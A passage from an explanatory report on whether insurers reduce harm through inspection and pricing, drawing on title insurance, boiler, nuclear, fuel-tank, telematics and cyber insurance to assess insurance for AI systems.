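| Useful search, low price | $300 | $50 | $400 | 12.5% | $250 |
| Useful search, high price | $300 | $50 | $1,000 | 5% | $250 |
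| Useless search, high price | $50 | $50 | $1,000 | 5% | $0 |

The first two insurers prevent the same amount of harm, but the second has a much lower loss ratio because it charges $600 more, perhaps to pay for referrals. The third works in a county with excellent records and few disputes. Its search prevents no claims, yet its loss ratio matches that of the second. An outsider sees only the premium and the claims that remain after the search. Measuring prevention also requires knowing how many claims would have occurred without the search, and an insurer's accounts never include that.

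Real figures can mislead in the same way. In 2025, claims cost insurers an average of $51 per policy from independent agents and $42 per policy from agents that the insurers partly or wholly owned. The average premium was $1,429 for the independent agents' policies and $999 for the others, so claims were 3.6% and 4.2% of premiums, respectively. The independent agents therefore look more careful by loss ratio but less careful by claims per policy. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the two groups may handle different kinds of property.

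### Refinancing without a title policy

A fair test would compare similar houses with and without a full search, and a federal pilot comes fairly close to that. Fannie Mae, a company under federal control, buys mortgages from lenders and normally expects evidence of good title, usually a lender's policy. In March 2024 its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved an exception for some refinances. Thompson (2024), in *Director Sandra Thompson's Statement on Title Acceptance Pilot*, said that homeowners were often surprised by the cost of refinancing, including the new lender's policy.

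Under a pilot, Fannie Mae accepts certain refinances "determined to have low title risk" without a lender's policy or a lawyer's opinion on the title, according to its *Pilot Transparency*. The pilot began in November 2024 and is due to end in November 2027. The loan must be less than 80% of the house's value, as American Banker's *Rate may allow some refinance loans to skip title policies* reports. FHFA's *Title Acceptance Pilot FAQs* (2024) says the pilot leaves out purchases because refinances are less risky, since the owner stays the same.

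The government moved to expand the pilot without waiting for it to end. FHFA announced an expansion in June 2026 (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae to expand title pilot on refinances*). In October, President Trump signed an order directing the agency to expand the waivers (Sexton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order targeting mortgage insurance and refinancing costs*). The news aggregator AiSeek describes the result as a permanent national programme for eligible refinances (*Trump order directs FHFA mortgage-insurance pilot and nationwide title-waiver program*, 2026).

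ALTA objects that "eliminating proven safeguards does not eliminate risk", as quoted in *Pulte says Fannie Mae title waiver pilot program poised for expansion* (Souza, 2026). But a larger pilot could save consumers up to $96 million a year without significantly increasing the risk of defects, according to an estimate cited in *Title Acceptance Pilot at Fannie Ready for Takeoff* (Hollier, 2025). The pilot could show which view is correct only if someone collects the necessary data.

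Fannie Mae chooses loans with low title risk for the waivers, so comparing them with all other refinances would make the waivers look safer than they are. A fair comparison would use loans that met the same standard but still had a full search and a policy. Ideally, a lottery would decide which eligible loans got the waiver. Researchers would also have to look for losses borne by the lender, Fannie Mae or the homeowner, because a loan without a policy cannot produce a title claim.

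The pilot's results will take years, because title claims arrive slowly and its oldest loans are only two years old. It would be quicker to run full searches now on a random sample of the waived loans and count the defects. Many defects never cost anyone money, though, so researchers would still need to estimate how many turn into losses.

Any insurer that sells inspection has the same problem. Suppose an AI insurer tests every customer's system and reports a loss ratio of 5% after two years. The tests may have worked, but the insurer may also have charged too much, excluded the likeliest losses or not yet received the claims. To find out, it could randomly assign customers a basic or a thorough test and compare the losses per customer, including losses its policies do not cover. It would also have to record which faults customers repaired, since finding a fault prevents no losses unless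 someone fixes it. Someone who earns no fee from the testing should do the comparison, for much the same reason that a company's chosen certifier is a poor judge of its AI system.

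## When does it pay an insurer to prevent a loss?

An inspection can prevent losses and still cost an insurer more than it saves. Whether it pays depends on the price of the inspection, how much it lowers the chance of a claim, and how much the insurer would have paid on that claim. It also depends on whether the insurer keeps the savings, since the customer may leave or a competitor may benefit.

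### The last dollar of inspection

Let *s* be the amount an insurer spends on inspecting a customer and repairing what it finds. Let *p(s)* be the chance of a claim after that spending, and *C* the amount the insurer would pay on the claim, including legal costs. The insurer's total expected cost is

*s + p(s)C*

Another dollar of inspection adds a dollar to the first term and changes the second by *p′(s)C*, where *p′(s)* is the rate at which the chance of a claim changes with spending. The rate is negative because inspection makes claims less likely. The insurer should keep spending as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected claims, and stop when

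*−p′(s)C = 1*

This assumes diminishing returns, with inspectors finding the obvious defects first and then fewer with each additional dollar spent. If even the early spending saves less than it costs, the insurer should not inspect at all. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, derives the same condition for someone who might injure others and must decide how careful to be. He counts everything the victim suffers as the loss, whereas an insurer counts only what it will have to pay.

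The table applies the condition to a title defect that would cost the insurer $40,000. The figures are illustrative.

| Spent on search and repair | Chance of a claim | Expected claims | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3% | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $200 | 1.6% | $640 | $840 |
| $400 | 0.8% | $320 | $720 |
| $600 | 0.2% | $80 | $680 |
| $800 | 0.1% | $40 | $840 |

A $600 search cuts the total expected cost from $1,200 to $680. Increasing search spending from $400 to $600 is worthwhile because the extra $200 removes $240 of expected claims, but another $200 would remove only $40. The insurer should therefore stop at about $600 and accept an occasional claim, even though a longer search would find more defects. A real insurer could only guess at the figures in the top row.

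### A $60,000 evaluation

Now suppose a company wants $1 million of liability cover for an AI agent that handles its clients' payments. These figures are illustrative too. Each year there is a 4% chance of a claim that uses up the whole limit. A $60,000 evaluation, including repairs, would cut that chance to 2%. The insurer's expected claims would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 a year, but paying for the evaluation would raise its total expected cost in the first year from $40,000 to $80,000.

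The insurer could break even in several ways. If the customer stays for three years and the repairs hold, the savings add up to $60,000. If the limit is $3 million and a claim would use all of it, the evaluation saves $60,000 in one year. Or the insurer could pay $20,000 and have the customer pay the other $40,000. The customer has its own reasons to avoid a failure, such as the deductible and angry clients.

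In the example, the title search costs half as much as the claims the insurer would otherwise expect, while the AI evaluation costs one and a half times a year's expected claims. A test can't save an insurer more than the claims it expected to pay, which are normally less than the premium. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers technology companies against claims over faulty products and services. Trout puts typical premiums for it at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, or $3,000 to $30,000 a year for a $1 million limit. At those prices, a $60,000 evaluation could not pay for itself within a year even if it prevented every claim.

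Testing is easier to justify on larger policies because a test costs about the same whatever the limit. If the premium is 1% of the limit, a $100 million policy brings in $1 million a year, and a $60,000 evaluation takes 6% of that. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly that size get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Cheaper tests would help smaller customers. If an insurer expects $5,000 of claims from a company's chatbot, a $500 automated test pays for itself by preventing a tenth of them.

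### Customers who leave and competitors who gain

The three-year calculation assumes that the customer stays and that the repairs last. Suppose instead that 80% of customers renew each year and that 80% of the evaluation's benefit survives each year's changes to the system. The insurer can then expect 64% of the first year's saving in the second year, 64% of that in the third, and so on. Ignoring interest, the total is $20,000 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about $55,600, which is slightly less than the evaluation cost. If *q* is the share of the saving that carries over from one year to the next, the insurer's condition becomes

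*−p′(s)C ÷ (1 − q) = 1*

The evaluation in the example breaks even when *q* is two-thirds.

American health insurance provides good evidence that turnover discourages prevention. Vaccinations and cancer screening cost an insurer money now and save on treatment later, perhaps after the customer has left. Li (2023), in *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision*, studied the marketplaces where people without employer or government insurance choose a policy each year. Insurers there kept an average of only 53% of their customers from one year to the next. People often leave these marketplaces when they find a job with health benefits, so Li used hiring trends across industries to separate the effect of turnover from other influences. One percentage point more turnover reduced insurers' spending on prevention by $5.31 per customer. For comparison, insurers in Utah spent about $106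 per customer.

Li then simulated the Utah market with one insurer instead of two. Spending on prevention rose to more than $300 per customer, and average medical costs fell by 2.7% to 6.5%. But the single insurer could also charge more. Depending on the assumptions, premiums fell by as much as 2.9% or rose by as much as 26.5%. Requiring the competing insurers to spend a minimum amount on prevention worked better. Minimums of up to $190 per customer lowered medical costs and premiums and raised the insurers' profits. These simulations are less certain than the turnover result, which comes from what insurers actually spent. A repair to an AI system may also protect it for much less time than a vaccination protects a person. An AI insurer would then lose less when a customer leaves, but it would also have less reason to pay for the repair.

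Title insurers mostly avoid this problem because an owner pays a single premium and has no reason to switch to a competitor the next year. They still lose some of the benefit when the house is sold or refinanced, because another insurer may then cover the cleaner title without having paid for the repairs to it.

An AI insurer would probably lose more to its competitors. Once it has paid $60,000 for an evaluation and the customer has fixed the faults, a competitor can offer the safer customer a lower premium because it doesn't have to recover that cost. Trout credits this point to Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who doubt that insurers prevent much harm.

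An evaluation of a widely used model can also benefit other companies that use it. If a $300,000 study of one model would prevent $20,000 of claims at each of 40 companies, it would save $800,000 altogether. But an insurer that covers ten of those companies would save only $200,000, so it would not pay for the study alone. Four such insurers could split the cost, and each would save $125,000 more than it spent. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, though Trout considers such cooperation the exception.

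The customer's own clients may benefit as well. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, considers firms such as translation agencies and audit practices that use AI but promise to pay damages if an error gets through. The promise is meant to show clients that the firm's staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. In Bauer's mathematical model, extra insurance widens the range of jobs for which the promise separates skilled firms from imitators only if the insurer audits the firms it covers. The clients benefit from the audit, but the insurer is not paid for that benefit, so it will tend to audit too little. Bauer works for a consultancy and has not tested the model on real insurers.

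Prevention can also shrink the market for insurance, because a customer whose risk has fallen may buy less cover or none. Economists have long worried about this. *Insurance Markets with Loss-Prevention Activity* (Schlesinger and Venezian, 1986) models companies that sell both insurance and prevention, to find which pattern of losses would be most profitable for them. An insurer is less likely to lose business by preventing losses if a lender or a law requires the cover.

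### Losses larger than the policy

An insurer ignores any harm above the policy limit, *C*. If *H* is the total harm, the public would want inspection to continue until *−p′(s)H = 1*. When *H* is larger than *C*, the insurer stops inspecting too soon.

Suppose a failure of the payment agent would cost the company's clients $5 million, while the policy still pays only $1 million. The evaluation now prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, well above its $60,000 cost, but the insurer still saves only $20,000. If the company could pay the other $4 million itself, it would save $80,000 on average and should pay for the evaluation. But a start-up with $500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so it would save only $10,000. The remaining $70,000 of the benefit would go to clients who would not have been fully compensated. They have the most to gain from the evaluation but probably don't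 know that anyone is considering it.

Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Full insurance is a bad deal for it. In an example from Shavell, someone with $30,000 in assets buys cover for $100,000 of possible harm, so 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, people who dislike risk buy insurance only if their assets exceed a certain level, and people who care only about average outcomes never buy it.

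A law could require businesses to buy liability insurance for their AI agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. An insurer can check that a payment agent stops for human approval more easily than it can check that anyone reads the invoices before approving them.

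Having few assets does not always make a company careless. According to Trout, the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that a company close to bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money that would otherwise go to its victims, which makes safety cheaper for the company. Shavell accepted the point but thought it mattered less when accidents were unlikely, so it should offer little reassurance about rare disasters.

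Title insurance has less of this problem because an owner's policy covers the full purchase price. The insurer stands to lose roughly what the owner does, at least until the house rises in value.

### Fewer claims without less harm

Liability insurers can also reduce claims without making anyone safer. The chance that an insurer pays is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that the victim then wins compensation. Suppose the 4% yearly chance of a claim in the example comes from an 8% chance that the payment agent harms a client and a 50% chance that the client then wins compensation.

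An evaluation that halves the chance of harm brings the figure down to 2%. A lawyer can achieve the same reduction by tightening the company's contracts and keeping embarrassing test results out of court, so that only a quarter of victims win. If the lawyer charges $10,000 and the evaluation costs $60,000, the lawyer is the better financial choice for the insurer. But hiring the lawyer wouldn't reduce the number of clients who lose money, and fewer of them would get it back.

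In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) concedes that "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety". He cites research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and focused less on improving the workplace. Critics have made a similar complaint about cyber insurance.

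The size of the problem depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, which courts often judge by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout argues that insurers then have good reason to bring customers up to the industry's usual standard but less reason to raise it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so lawyers have less to argue about and preventing accidents becomes more attractive. By contrast, R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* argues that strict liability has held back pollution insurance, because a company may have to pay for an accident even after investing in prevention. Both views could be right, since strict liability might make insurers more interested in safety while leaving fewer of them willing to sell cover.

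Title insurers can also avoid a claim without removing its cause, as with the exception for the house buyer's $9,000 debt. The buyer already knew about that debt, but the victim of an AI failure usually has no say in what the policy excludes.

### Do insurers reduce harm overall?

Regulation by insurance has both supporters and sceptics. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing regulation* that insurers can reduce harm overall, sometimes better than governments. Insurers collect data on many customers' losses, so they often know better than any one customer which precautions are worth the money. They also compete, so an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can win customers by requiring it and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs. An insurer can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer decide, whereas a government agency typically has to choose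 whether to impose it on everyone.

Ben-Shahar and Logue list eleven tools, most of which match the seven that Baker and Swedloff identified. Their additions are safety codes that insurers write themselves, steps to limit the damage after a loss, and the power to cancel a policy if the customer lied to get it. According to the R Street Institute, ski resort insurers combine several tools by sending their own experts to inspect the lifts as a condition of cover.

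The power to cancel a policy makes some checks much cheaper. According to the Cato Institute article by the same two professors, an insurer can accept what applicants tell it and investigate only those who later make a claim. If checking an application costs $5,000, checking 100 costs $500,000, but checking only the four that lead to claims costs $20,000. An AI company that expects such a check has good reason to be truthful about whether its agent needs human approval for large payments. The threat of cancellation doesn't help with faults the company doesn't know about, which are the kind an evaluation is supposed to find.

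Sceptics reply that most of these tools only restore precautions that insurance discourages. In section 1, the insurer had to require the check on large payments only because insurance had made it unprofitable for the retailer. Losses ended up the same as if the retailer had never bought a policy. Trout reports a related point from Abraham and Schwarcz, that a deductible is better understood as an absence of insurance than as a way of preventing losses.

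Trout's framework starts from this objection. Insurance can reduce harm below its uninsured level only if uninsured companies take too little care, so he first asks why they might. They may have few assets, expect a government bailout, or worry that competitors will copy their safety research. Their managers may be overconfident, as he thinks the founders of technology start-ups often are. Financial trouble can lead to too much care or too little. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a company that mainly fears ruin from a lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, because its owners would lose future profits as well as current assets, while a company that mainly fears running out of money takes too little. An AI start-up spending heavily to win customers is probably closer to the second.

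Whether insurers then improve matters depends, for Trout, on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market:

- Large companies justify individual attention from an insurer, while small firms and consumers usually do not.
- Rare but enormous losses force an insurer to study a risk before covering it. With small losses, it can sell limited policies and wait to see what claims arrive.
- Insurers that specialize in one industry tend to prevent more losses, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be effective.
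- An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the savings from its own work.

Some of the evidence he gathers fits this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it, while insurance against rare and serious accidents, such as leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. In a study of American drivers, those who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. They were already safer than average, so the programme might have a smaller or larger effect on other drivers.

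Trout does not estimate how large any of these effects are, and his framework has so many factors that it could explain almost any result after the fact. He works for an AI insurance company but says he completed the research before joining it. The framework does not fit title insurance well. Title insurance customers are mostly households and typical losses are modest, so the framework might predict that insurers would do little to prevent losses, but agents search almost every title. The poor fit may be partly because Trout is mainly concerned with liability insurance. But it also suggests that a cheap, routine inspection can pay even when the policy is small, provided that customers have to buy the cover.

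### The conditions that favour title insurers

Inspection reduces claims only if the defect already exists and somebody can find and repair it. The table lists these and the other conditions that help title insurers, with the corresponding questions for AI.

| Condition | Title insurance | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The defect exists before cover begins | Yes, under ordinary policies | How many losses come from faults present at launch, and how many from later updates or new uses? |
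| An inspector can find it | Mostly, but forged signatures and concealed heirs can escape a search | Do tests find the faults that later cause claims? |
| Someone can cure it | Usually, and often with the seller's money | Can a deployer fix a fault in a model that another company controls? |
| It stays cured | Yes, once the county records the repair | Does the repair survive the next change to the system? |
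| Inspection is cheap relative to the expected loss | Probably, though nobody has measured the losses avoided | Can a useful test cost much less than the premium? |
| Someone compels purchase | Yes, mortgage lenders | Will clients, investors or the law require cover? |

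## Where else have insurers inspected first, and what happened in cyber insurance?

Insurers have inspected steam boilers since the middle of the nineteenth century, and insurers of factories, building projects and nuclear plants also examine their customers before covering them. Some of these kinds of insurance meet several of the conditions that favour title insurers. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a closer match for AI, but its insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires. The table compares the older kinds of insurance and the crash tests that car insurers pay for.

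| Line | Who examines the risk | What they can require | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | The insurer's engineers | Repairs, since many boilers cannot legally run without a certificate | The owner, through the premium |
| Factories | Engineers at an insurer that the factory owners own | Fire precautions, as a condition of cover | The factory owners, who get unspent premiums back |
| Surety bonds | The bond company's underwriters | Sound finances and a good record | The contractor, who usually adds the cost to its bid |
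| Nuclear liability | Engineers from the insurers' pool | Little directly, but plants that rate badly pay a surcharge | The power company |
| Crash tests | A research institute | Nothing, though it publishes the results | Car insurers jointly |

### Boilers, factories and builders

In the 1850s, American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Munich Re now owns Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB).

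Boiler insurance began as inspection alone. Boiler users in Manchester, England, formed an inspection association after a disastrous explosion in 1854, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for American actuaries from about 1916. The association did not pay for explosions, but in 1859 another English company added an insurance policy to the inspections, and HSB brought the combination to the United States in 1866. By Munich Re's account, HSB's founders saw the policy mainly as a reason to have the inspection and a guarantee of its quality.

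By Fitch's time, about half of all premium income went to inspection. He warned that cutting this spending could cause a proportionally larger rise in claims. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous, including 453 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

Those numbers suggest that inspectors prevented some explosions, but Fitch did not compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones. He came closest when he remarked that locomotive boilers, which were mostly uninsured, exploded often. Those explosions seemed to decline after a federal commission took control of the boilers' design and inspection, so inspection may have worked there without insurance.

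Boiler inspectors get much of their power from the law. HSB said in its financial filing for 1993 that customers could not legally operate many types of equipment without a certificate from the insurer or another inspection agency. An owner who ignores the inspector may have to shut the boiler down, much as a house seller who ignores the title agent may lose the sale. This was a large business, and HSB earned $448.6 million in insurance premiums in 1996.

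Loss ratios for boiler and machinery insurance sometimes look as low as those for title insurance. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* puts HSB's ratio for this line in Missouri at 3.4% in 2023. HSB also paid claims worth 66% of its premiums for the line there that year, but it had presumably counted most of them as losses in earlier years. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Boiler and Machinery Business in Mississippi for Year Ended 12/31/2003* and its tables for 2004 and 2005 show how quickly a record of low losses can end.

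| Insurer | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Mutual | 6.8% | 0.3% | 116.0% | 38% |
| HSB | 29.7% | −1.9% | 105.5% | 43% |

HSB's ratio for 2004 is negative because the company lowered its estimates of earlier claims. Hurricane Katrina, which struck Mississippi in 2005, may explain much of the jump. An AI insurer that has had few claims for two years could be in the same position as these companies at the end of 2004.

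Factory Mutual grew out of insurers that New England mill owners set up for themselves. Zachariah Allen, who owned a mill in Rhode Island, started the first in 1835 after his insurer refused to lower his premium in return for fire precautions. A mutual's members get back whatever it doesn't spend, so a careless member costs the others money, which gives them a reason to monitor each other. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as successful regulators involve mutuals. But mutuals can also choose careful members, so a low rate of fires doesn't prove that the mutual made anyone more careful. AI companies might hesitate to join a mutual if their competitors would learn about faults in their systems.

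A surety bond guarantees that a building contractor will finish a job. If the contractor fails, the bond company, or surety, pays for the work and can demand the money back from the contractor. Most insurers expect claims and price for them, but sureties try to avoid paying any. They study a contractor's accounts, past projects and current workload, and refuse to back a job that looks too big. US law requires bonds on most large federal construction projects, so a contractor that can't get one can't win those projects.

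The project's owner clearly benefits from this vetting, but it may not reduce the total number of failed projects. A contractor that can't get a bond may find a client who doesn't ask for one. The same could happen if an AI insurer rejected weak applicants without helping them fix anything.

### Nuclear plants and crash tests

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells all the nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Power companies buy it to meet a federal requirement, and it covers each site for up to $500 million. The average 2025 premium for a one-reactor site was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. That is 0.22% of the limit, but it is enough to pay for a good deal of engineering.

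American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the pool's engineers inspect sites to gather information for pricing and to recommend improvements. They are also involved while a plant is being designed and built. The host of *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, says this work "quietly determines whether projects move forward".

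The inspections also produce an engineering rating, and a poor rating can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, so the insurers' engineers can apparently tell better plants from worse ones. It is harder to know whether their visits made any plant safer, because the NRC and the institute were inspecting the same plants. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the whole system as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies.

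The pool also seems to have judged the overall danger well, even though it had very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that the insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor. The latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. The insurers may have been partly lucky, since a cautious insurer with no competitors will probably charge a high price whatever it believes about the risk.

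Insurers tend to inspect for whatever is likely to cost them money. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that nuclear insurance was originally meant to protect policyholders financially in a major accident, but that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the insurance pool. The pool's engineers therefore inspected the plants with those claims in mind.

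Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new models into barriers and publishes the results. Buyers are free to ignore the results, but manufacturers still don't want to sell a car that does badly. Trout notes that insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and that they lobbied for compulsory airbags. It is hard to say how much sooner cars became safer as a result.

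One crash test provides information about every car of that model, so it costs very little per driver. A shared study of a widely used AI model would have the same advantage. But a crash test provides no information about the driver, and testing the model behind a payment agent would likewise not show whether a company had given the agent too much access to its bank account.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

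The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from gas stations. Steel fuel tanks rust underground and can leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring most tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, either from an insurer or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up very similar funds. Such funds typically charged about $100 a tank, however old or rusty it was, and got most of their money from fuel taxes.

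By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. Another refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975. An owner replacing a tank could pay $2,600 to $3,000 extra for a double-walled one and save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest.

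*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. The table shows average annual leaks per 100 facilities.

| State | Cover from mid-1995 | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

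Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, that saved about $400 million.

Stations closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so closures alone don't explain the difference. Michigan owners seem to have dealt with their worst tanks sooner. When the federal exemption for older tanks ended, the number of active facilities dropped abruptly in Illinois but not in Michigan, where most owners of those tanks had already upgraded or left the business.

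Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day and regulators required a check for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. A bigger concern is that Michigan had more leaks to begin with, so it had more room to improve. The study also relies on one state's change of policy, and something else that happened in Michigan at about the same time could have affected the result.

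Even if the result is right, it shows only that insurance priced by risk prevented more leaks than insurance that charged everyone the same. It doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurance might do better than fines, which a small firm can escape by going bankrupt.

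Tank insurers could learn much of what they needed from a few facts, such as a tank's age and material, without digging it up. An AI insurer could do the same only if it knew which facts about a system predict claims.

### Drivers who accept a tracking device

Monitoring a customer after cover begins can also reduce claims. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American car insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speeding, night driving and hard braking, and drivers with good scores paid less when they renewed. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

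Jin and Vasserman found that drivers made about 30% fewer claims while the insurer was monitoring them. They compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims after monitoring ended, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. They found no similar change in later periods, when nobody had a device, which makes it less likely that claims in the two groups were following different trends.

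Safer drivers were also more likely to choose monitoring, which explained 36% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The other 64% came from monitored drivers changing how they drove. The scores also helped the insurer predict later claims. In the six months after monitoring, drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while those with the worst had 40% more. The device therefore helped with both moral hazard and adverse selection.

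However, only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to accept monitoring. When they simulated a rule requiring the insurer to share its data with competitors, the insurer had less reason to pay drivers to take part, so fewer did and customers were worse off. Sharing test results among AI insurers would spread the cost of testing, but it has the same drawback.

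The drivers' improvement did not last after monitoring ended, and staff who check a payment agent's transfers might similarly become less careful after an evaluation.

### How cyber insurers came to rely on questionnaires

Companies have been able to buy cyber insurance for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it has done little to reduce customers' risk and that AI insurance is likely to have the same problems. Schwarcz is one of the two law professors whose doubts about regulation by insurance Trout set out to answer.

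Cyber insurers started with very little data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which companies usually kept quiet about for fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. As insurers expanded their cover, they built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

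Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Their standard method is a long questionnaire, which often doesn't show how a company has set up its defences. An insurer might ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The company could honestly answer yes and still have an old administrator's account that needs only a password.

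Insurers can't measure security well, so they set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spends $50,000 on better security may pay the same premium as before. In Michigan, by contrast, a station owner could see exactly how much a better tank would save.

Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers don't inspect more thoroughly because most lack the technical staff, and because customers and brokers push for a quick, undemanding process. An insurer that asks for too much may lose the customer to a competitor that asks for less.

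Low premiums probably also limit how much cyber insurers inspect. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, or $500 to $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. If a cyber insurer spent half the premium on inspection, as boiler insurers did in 1916, it would have at most $2,500 a year for a customer with that much cover, which would not pay for a specialist to spend much time examining the company's network.

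In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. Trout dates the surge to 2020 and 2021 and blames the pandemic, because companies sent employees home before securing remote access to their systems. That explanation is plausible for the later claims, but if Schwarcz and Wolff's earlier dates are right, the surge began before the pandemic.

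Insurers can't always learn from these attacks which defences failed, because the lawyers they provide to oversee investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record or share that information. Opponents could use it in a lawsuit. Even an insurer's own claims files may not show which safeguards a customer had when the attack happened. The title insurer that recovered $10 million by reviewing paid claims for its agents' mistakes could do so only because it had that kind of detail about its claims.

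Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers ended up limiting their customers' liability more than their customers' risk of attack. Calling a lawyer early makes a lawsuit easier to defend but doesn't prevent the next attack.

### Did cyber insurers' requirements reduce claims?

Many cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers some of the credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. According to the article, insurers became nervous in the 2010s because they could not assess the risk of attacks, and companies adopted stronger safeguards as a result.

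Some insurers, including Coalition, also scan applicants' systems from the internet. A scan can find outdated software or a remote login page that anyone can reach. It costs little and the insurer can repeat it throughout the year, so it suits a policy with a small premium. But it examines only what is visible from outside. A scan of the retailer's payment agent might find an exposed login page, but it would not show who approves large transfers.

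Both practices could plausibly prevent attacks, but good public evidence that they reduced claims is hard to find. Tech Policy Press gives no claims figures, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Comparing customers with and without multi-factor authentication would not show whether it reduces claims, because companies that adopt it early are probably more careful in other ways. A better test would compare claims from similar customers of one insurer as it imposed the requirement on them at different times.

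Trout views cyber insurance more favourably. He points out that insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, even though two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses that year. In 2024, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested premiums did not rise much. The loss ratio has also returned to its earlier level since the ransomware surge.

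These figures are better evidence of profitable pricing than of prevention. Much of the NotPetya loss fell on ordinary property policies, including those of the drug company Merck, and that part did not affect the loss ratio for cyber insurance. Higher premiums can also lower a loss ratio even if no customer becomes safer. Trout himself cautions that the industry's totals are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers, and that many policies cap or exclude catastrophic losses.

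The two sides disagree less about AI than this dispute suggests. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout says he is arguing for "engagement and intervention", not "blind optimism". He thinks insurers could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, but doesn't expect them to do so without government action.

### What cyber insurers lacked

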